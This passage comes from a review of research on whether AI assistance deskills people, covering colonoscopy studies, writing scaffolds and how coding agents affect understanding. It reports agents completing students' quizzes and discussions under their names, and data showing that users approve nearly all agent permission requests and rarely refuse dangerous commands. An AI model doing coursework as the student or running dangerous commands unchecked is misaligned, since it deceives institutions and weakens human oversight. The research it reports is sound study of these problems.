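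Also, nobody examined the patients twice, so a lower rate could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are too rare to support firm conclusions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians keep their skills. But a Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did measure this and found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

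| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while they had it. Their later patients were older and differed in other ways, but after adjustment for these differences, the doctors' detection rate without AI was about the same as at the start. So they apparently neither learned from AI nor lost skill by using it. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. A modest loss is still possible, since the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24 percent.

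Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less widely on a day without AI, then search properly again after a few weeks without it. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, but it would matter just as much to patients examined in the meantime.

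However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, they relied on it too little for their results to show what happens to doctors who come to depend on it.

In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of endoscopists' later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six trainees, so this is weak evidence. But it's plausible that AI that marks possible polyps teaches beginners what polyps look like, because they still have to steer the camera, examine the spot and decide what it is, whereas the engineers who had AI write everything had no such work left.

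### A scaffold for workplace writing

Kewenig and colleagues' experiment with planning panels is the closest to Ines's job. One of the two briefs was a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week. The panels included questions about readers and goals, and also offered ways to analyse the issue, structures for the brief and points to consider.

The briefs written with the panels scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, but they took 28 minutes instead of 16. On the second brief, without the panels, both groups took about 11 minutes, and the earlier panel users kept most of their advantage. An employer who looked only at the first brief might reasonably decide that the panels weren't worth the time. The extra 12 minutes would be well worth it if the benefit lasted for months, but Kewenig and colleagues didn't measure anyone's writing after that session.

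The size of the benefit is uncertain too. When a language model scored the briefs from 1 to 4, the advantage on the first brief was only 0.09 points. Human raters, who scored a fifth of the briefs, found a much larger advantage of 0.44 points and were especially impressed by the proposals' feasibility. They saw the original headings and lists, which the researchers had removed for the model, so better presentation may explain part of the difference.

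People using the panels also felt less in control. They rated the mental load at 4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0 for the others, and this difference almost disappeared once the panels were gone. Some said they needed more time or lacked the expertise to choose between goals. Trainees may therefore struggle with the panels' questions, which specialists may already have answered for themselves.

The panels also seem to have kept people more involved in the work. Three days later, 65 percent of the panel users who answered a follow-up survey could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of those who had used an ordinary assistant. The marking was generous, and naming the topic of the other brief also counted as correct. Nobody wrote without AI, so we don't know how many would have forgotten anyway. Forgetting is harmless if the brief goes into a file, but Ines may have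 to answer councillors' questions about hers.

### When is handing over the work a loss?

Paul loses very little by having the assistant write his letter. He seldom writes one, and he can check it because he knows which part of the roof leaks and when he first complained. Like students who use AI to write essays, he will remember the text less well than if he had written it himself, but that matters only if the landlord phones. Panels asking about his goals would waste his time. But if the assistant also told him that his lease lets him stop paying rent, he couldn't tell whether that was true. He would need a lawyer to check, and practising his writing wouldn't help.

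Whether a programmer should have AI write all her code depends on how much she will use the library. It's sensible if she needs Trio for one afternoon and someone competent checks the code, but a poor choice if she will work with Trio all year. The engineers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but scored 65 percent instead of 39. If the way they worked caused the difference, she could make up those minutes the first time she found an error on her own.

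Ines's first year at the council is the case most like school. If the assistant chooses her arguments, she misses the practice she needs, just as she would have with the essay on advertising. Her incentives are also like a student's, because her manager sees a good brief today but won't notice for years that she hasn't learned to write one. She would do better to write a draft first and then ask for objections. But we can infer almost nothing about her from the size of the losses in Chinese schools. Those pupils handed over homework in most subjects and then sat exams on it, whereas Ines will also learn from meetings, colleagues and whatever happens when the council follows her advice.

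Ten years later, Ines could reasonably let AI write the routine briefs. Pupils who finished their homework early seldom used the time to study, but at work there is usually something else to do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in which 36.9 percent described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports, and people who can produce something new with AI haven't necessarily learned to do it themselves. Still, if Ines uses the time she saves to write the hardest briefs herself, she gets more demanding practice than before, though she may get rusty if she hands those over too. The endoscopy studies are the nearest evidence on how quickly that happens, but spotting a polyp is too different from building an argument to give her a useful estimate.

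Even experts lose something when they hand over certain kinds of writing. Suppose the council asks Ines whether to close a library. She may discover only while writing that her two best reasons contradict each other, which is an example of what Scardamalia and Bereiter called knowledge transforming. If an assistant writes the recommendation and she just approves it, she may keep her skill, but the council gets advice that nobody has thought through, and her employer is paying her partly for that thinking. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study of knowledge work in which people who had enough time thought more critically, remembered more and produced better work if they didn't start with an AI. Ines could work out her own position first and let the assistant help with the rest.

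For the endoscopists, accepting some loss of skill could be the right choice. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that figure is right, and that doctors who use AI regularly also find adenomas in 6.0 percent fewer of all the patients they examine without it. The overall effect then depends on how often the AI is on:

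| Patients examined with AI | Change in share with a detected adenoma |
|---|---|
| 90% | +6.7 points |
| 50% | +1.1 points |
| 25% | −2.5 points |

On these assumptions, a hospital gains if it uses AI for more than about 43 percent of patients, and gains most if it uses it for all of them. Both inputs are uncertain. Pedersen and colleagues cite studies of everyday practice in which AI helped much less than in the trials, and doctors who rely on AI might also benefit less from it. But the calculation shows why a decline in unaided skill isn't enough to make AI a bad idea. Patients care whether the doctor and the AI together find the adenoma, unlike a student's assignment, where unaided skill is the point.

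### Who sets the unaided test?

A hospital can do this calculation only if someone has measured how its doctors perform without AI. The Polish centres had this data only because they were taking part in a trial in which AI was repeatedly switched off. Most workplaces have no such records. Kewenig and colleagues describe research at one high-stakes workplace where early gains from AI hid a decline in experts' judgement that became visible only later.

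Competitive programming is unusual in having regular tests without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that enforces no limit on AI, and checked which of them qualified for two supervised, in-person international contests that ban it. Yao concludes that the results are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and keeping out those who use it as a substitute. The evidence is indirect because Yao inferred how people used AI from their practice records, but it suggests that an occasional supervised test can separate people whose everyday work looks the same.

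Ines could do something similar by writing one brief every few months without AI and having a colleague compare it with her earlier unaided ones. If it was worse, she could write more of them herself for a while. This would take several hours each time, so she should test only the skills she expects to need when the assistant is unavailable or wrong.

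## What changes when people direct AI agents instead of writing with an assistant?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a folder of files. It plans, acts, checks the result and chooses the next step, often without user input. The user still has to set the goal, perhaps divide it into parts, check the final result and decide whether to use it.

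Nearly all the evidence on how directing AI agents affects people's understanding comes from programming. In the most direct experiment, people who had an agent write their code did the task better but knew less about the code afterwards. Apparently nobody has run a similar experiment with essays or reports.

### One report, produced two ways

Suppose the council wants a report from Ines on whether to close a branch library. With a chat assistant, she looks up the visitor numbers, pastes them in, asks what to conclude from them, rejects one of the reasons it offers, and assembles the report section by section. With an agent, she types one instruction, gives it access to the council's files, and gets a six-page report half an hour later.

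| Part of the work | With a chat assistant | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Ines | Ines |
| Deciding what to look into | Ines, one request at a time | Agent |
| Finding the figures | Ines | Agent |
| Weighing the reasons | Ines and the assistant | Agent |
| Wording | Mostly the assistant | Agent |
| Checking | Ines, a passage at a time | Ines, all at the end |
| Deciding what to recommend | Ines | Ines, unless she just approves the draft |

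She could change either column. She might give the agent two pages of instructions that include her own reasons, or ask the chat assistant for the whole report at once, as Paul did with his essay. But a chat assistant stops after every reply, so someone who wants a long report usually has to think about what to ask next, whereas an agent can keep working without further input.

### What does offloading research predict?

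If people remember best what they produced themselves, Ines should remember the question she set but little of the argument. She should remember less than if she had written with a chat assistant, because she handed over more of the work. Knowing that councillors will question her about the report should reduce the loss.

Many of the scaffolds described so far would have no draft or ongoing conversation to respond to. MAIKE's questions addressed a weakness in a student's draft, and CoMeT's next hint depended on the learner's last message. Ines has written no draft and sent only one message. A tool could present questions to her before the agent starts or after it finishes, but there is no obvious point to give her a hint while it works.

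An agent's record of its steps may be a better worked example than a finished essay, because it can include searches that led nowhere and drafts it replaced. Ines could learn from that record if she read it, but in coding, at least, there is a lot to read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four instructions from the user, and each produced 2,400 words of output on average, for a total of nearly 10,000 words, or about 40 minutes of reading.

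### Do people understand what an agent wrote for them?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. About half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave at most a few lines of generic code, so they had to write the program themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

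The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Then everyone answered questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from any snippets in the questions:

| Question | Used the agent | Wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
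| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the second question, so the agent's users could barely recognise their own programs. But they predicted the effects of a change as well as the others did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions were too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. If the second explanation is right, Ines might know what her report recommends but have trouble saying what each section contributes.

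Afterwards, everyone had to add features to their page using only the limited chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' model, better starting code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points out of 100, and weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between groups, because the experiment randomised who got the agent but not how well people understood their code.

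The experiment compares delegating code with writing it, so it doesn't show that an agent is worse for understanding than an ordinary chatbot, which would also have written the program if asked. It also tested everyone the same day. The students sent the agent about six instructions each, so they were more involved than someone who sends one and leaves.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested an ordinary chatbot. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short piece of code alone and another with the chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants found 89 percent of the errors in code they had written alone, 80 percent in code from the chatbot and 67 percent in code they had never seen. So asking for code,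 judging it and fitting it in builds some understanding. With an agent's code, the share of errors found might fall between the last two figures, since the user does less of that work, but the experiment didn't include an agent.

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and checking the result later took only half a minute longer. That seems worthwhile even with a few more missed errors. But each task was to write a single function, and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program.

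Finished work can also be a poor guide to what its author understands. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can work as an agent. For eight of them, performance matched understanding. Of the other two, one couldn't explain a solution that passed 112 of 136 tests, while the other clearly explained one that passed only 31.

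### How closely do people check an agent's work?

In the sessions Anthropic studied, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20 percent of the decisions about how to build it. A language model identified and sorted these decisions, so the percentages are rough. They also don't measure how much thought people put into a decision. Typing "make me a budgeting app" counts as a planning decision, even if the person gave it little thought.

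Checking is easier to skip when people direct agents. *Soei* (2026), a study of 45 real sessions with coding agents, found that about a quarter of the interactions that changed code ended unverified. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did, and most found supervising the agents demanding even when their own workload fell. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people grant it more freedom as they gain experience. This may reflect reasonable trust, and it isn't evidence that experienced users understand less.

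The best figures on attention are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code asked permission for a single action, users approved 97 percent of the time. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session that included a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 14 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the request came early in the session and 5 percent when it came after fifty or more others.

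The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, people who miss a dangerous command probably aren't learning much from the routine ones. When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. They evidently read plans more critically, though rejecting a plan doesn't show how well they understood it.

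### Students who send an agent to class

Paul had little to do for his essay, but he still had to paste in the question and hand in the reply. A browser agent can do both. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills warns that a student could tell a browser to log in to Canvas, a platform where many colleges run their courses, and complete everything due that day. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration by the educator David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent checked the to-do list in Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

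Some students have agents do their coursework. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) says teachers at California's community colleges have reported agents completing quizzes, discussions and assignments. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report from August, describes US students handing entire online courses to agents, which watch the videos, write the papers and join discussions under the student's name. In November, The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) reported on an app that completes and submits college homework automatically.

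None of these reports includes a count of the students involved. *Patterns from My Classes* (2025), one teacher's notes on quiz logs, comes closest. The teacher saw nothing suspicious in September 2025 but several apparent agent users in each class by November. Some of the suspected students wrote to say they hadn't used AI on the quizzes, and the teacher wasn't sure what the logs meant.

No experiment has measured what students learn when an AI agent completes their quizzes, but a student who never sees a quiz can't learn from it. McMaster University points out that many online quizzes are meant to give students practice in recalling material, and that students who skip this practice may still appear successful.

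Agents also make researchers' measures of bypassing less reliable. If Paul sends one instruction for a week's assignments, he looks like a very light user in a count of messages. Homework time was a useful clue in China because students who copied finished quickly, but an agent that plays the course videos can log hours of activity while Paul is asleep.

### Which scaffolds have researchers tested?

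A scaffold for agent users could come before the run, during it or after it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, suggests that scaffolds are hardest to fit in during the run. Users were content to set limits beforehand or review the outcome afterwards. During a run, they objected to being asked to approve a step they had already authorised, or to requests that appeared where they couldn't answer them.

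Before the run, Ines could write down what she wants to find out and how to divide the work. The nearest test of this is Kewenig and colleagues' experiment with planning panels, but its participants used a chat assistant. Many coding agents offer a "plan mode", in which the agent proposes a plan for the user to approve. Balepur and colleagues note that whether this protects understanding is an open question. Based on the generation effect, Ines should get more from listing her own five questions about the library than from approving the agent's five.

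After an agent finishes, a user can review the result in pieces. In the web page experiment, the seven people who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for the six who let changes through by sending another instruction. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with, and people chose how to review, so this is weak evidence that reviewing in pieces helps. Even these reviewers scored below the average of about 84 percent for people who wrote the code, which suggests a limit to how much this kind of review can help.

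She could also explain the report in her own words before accepting it. This seems the most promising idea because it makes her produce something and would expose gaps she might miss on a quick read. Apparently nobody has tested whether it improves understanding of an agent's work. Having the agent explain is different, and the six students who asked for that scored 64 percent, among the lowest of any group, perhaps because they were already lost when they asked.

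| Scaffold | Tested on understanding? |
|---|---|
| Stating goals and dividing the task first | Only with a chat assistant, and only for recall of the topic |
| Approving the agent's plan | No |
| Reviewing changes one file at a time | Only by comparing people who chose to |
| Explaining the result before accepting it | No |
| Seeing a map of how a program's parts connect | Yes, with 16 developers |
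| Previewing what each action will change | No |
| Giving less help as the learner improves | No |

The map, an interface that Oertel and colleagues cite, shifted developers' understanding of agent-written projects towards the relationships between components. This is encouraging, but far from showing that they understood more overall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* only hypothesizes that previews would lead to closer review and better decisions. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) argues from older research on learning that agents in education need deliberate friction and fading. This may well be right, but it is still a proposal.

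None of these scaffolds would keep a student thinking if he had an agent take his course for him, because he could have it write the plan and the explanation too.

### Is directing an agent a skill worth practising?

People who are more optimistic about agents argue that all this measures the wrong thing. Ines doesn't need to remember each sentence of a report any more than a newspaper editor needs to remember each article. On this view, directing an agent exercises judgement about what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) argues that in software, engineers keep control of the design, the purpose and the final judgement of quality, and spend the time they save on harder problems.

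Professionals seem to care about that judgement. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 67 of 99 experienced developers surveyed named qualities, such as correctness and readability, that they wanted to maintain when using agents. These are stated values, though, and many developers elsewhere admit they check very little.

Anthropic's sessions provide better evidence that directing takes skill. A language model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, meaning hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Knowing how to program mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and people in other jobs 29 percent. An accountant who knows exactly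 which rules a script has to follow can direct an agent well without being able to write the script.

Expertise and success are probably linked, but the method may exaggerate the link. The model rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore have been rated as more expert because the session went smoothly.

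A bigger gap in the argument is that these sessions show that people who already understand a subject get more from an agent, but not that directing one teaches them the subject. The accountant learned the rules by doing accounts. Trainees who hand that work to agents from their first day risk never-skilling, and so may never become good at directing agents either. Balepur and colleagues' results make this worry more concrete, since novices using the agent submitted pages as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well.

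People may still get better at directing agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which robotics engineers tried an agent. Their inexperience with agents was a major factor in the results. By the second day, their code was closer in quality and readability to code written without AI, though it still worked less well. Two days is too short to show how far that improvement would go or whether it came from practice.

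A course could also openly teach students how to direct AI agents. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that students document how they directed and assessed the AI's help. Ines would have plenty to document about her library report if she had divided the question herself and sent back a section that ignored the cost of closing. Paul could ask his agent to write the documentation too, so his teacher would still need to ask him about it in person.
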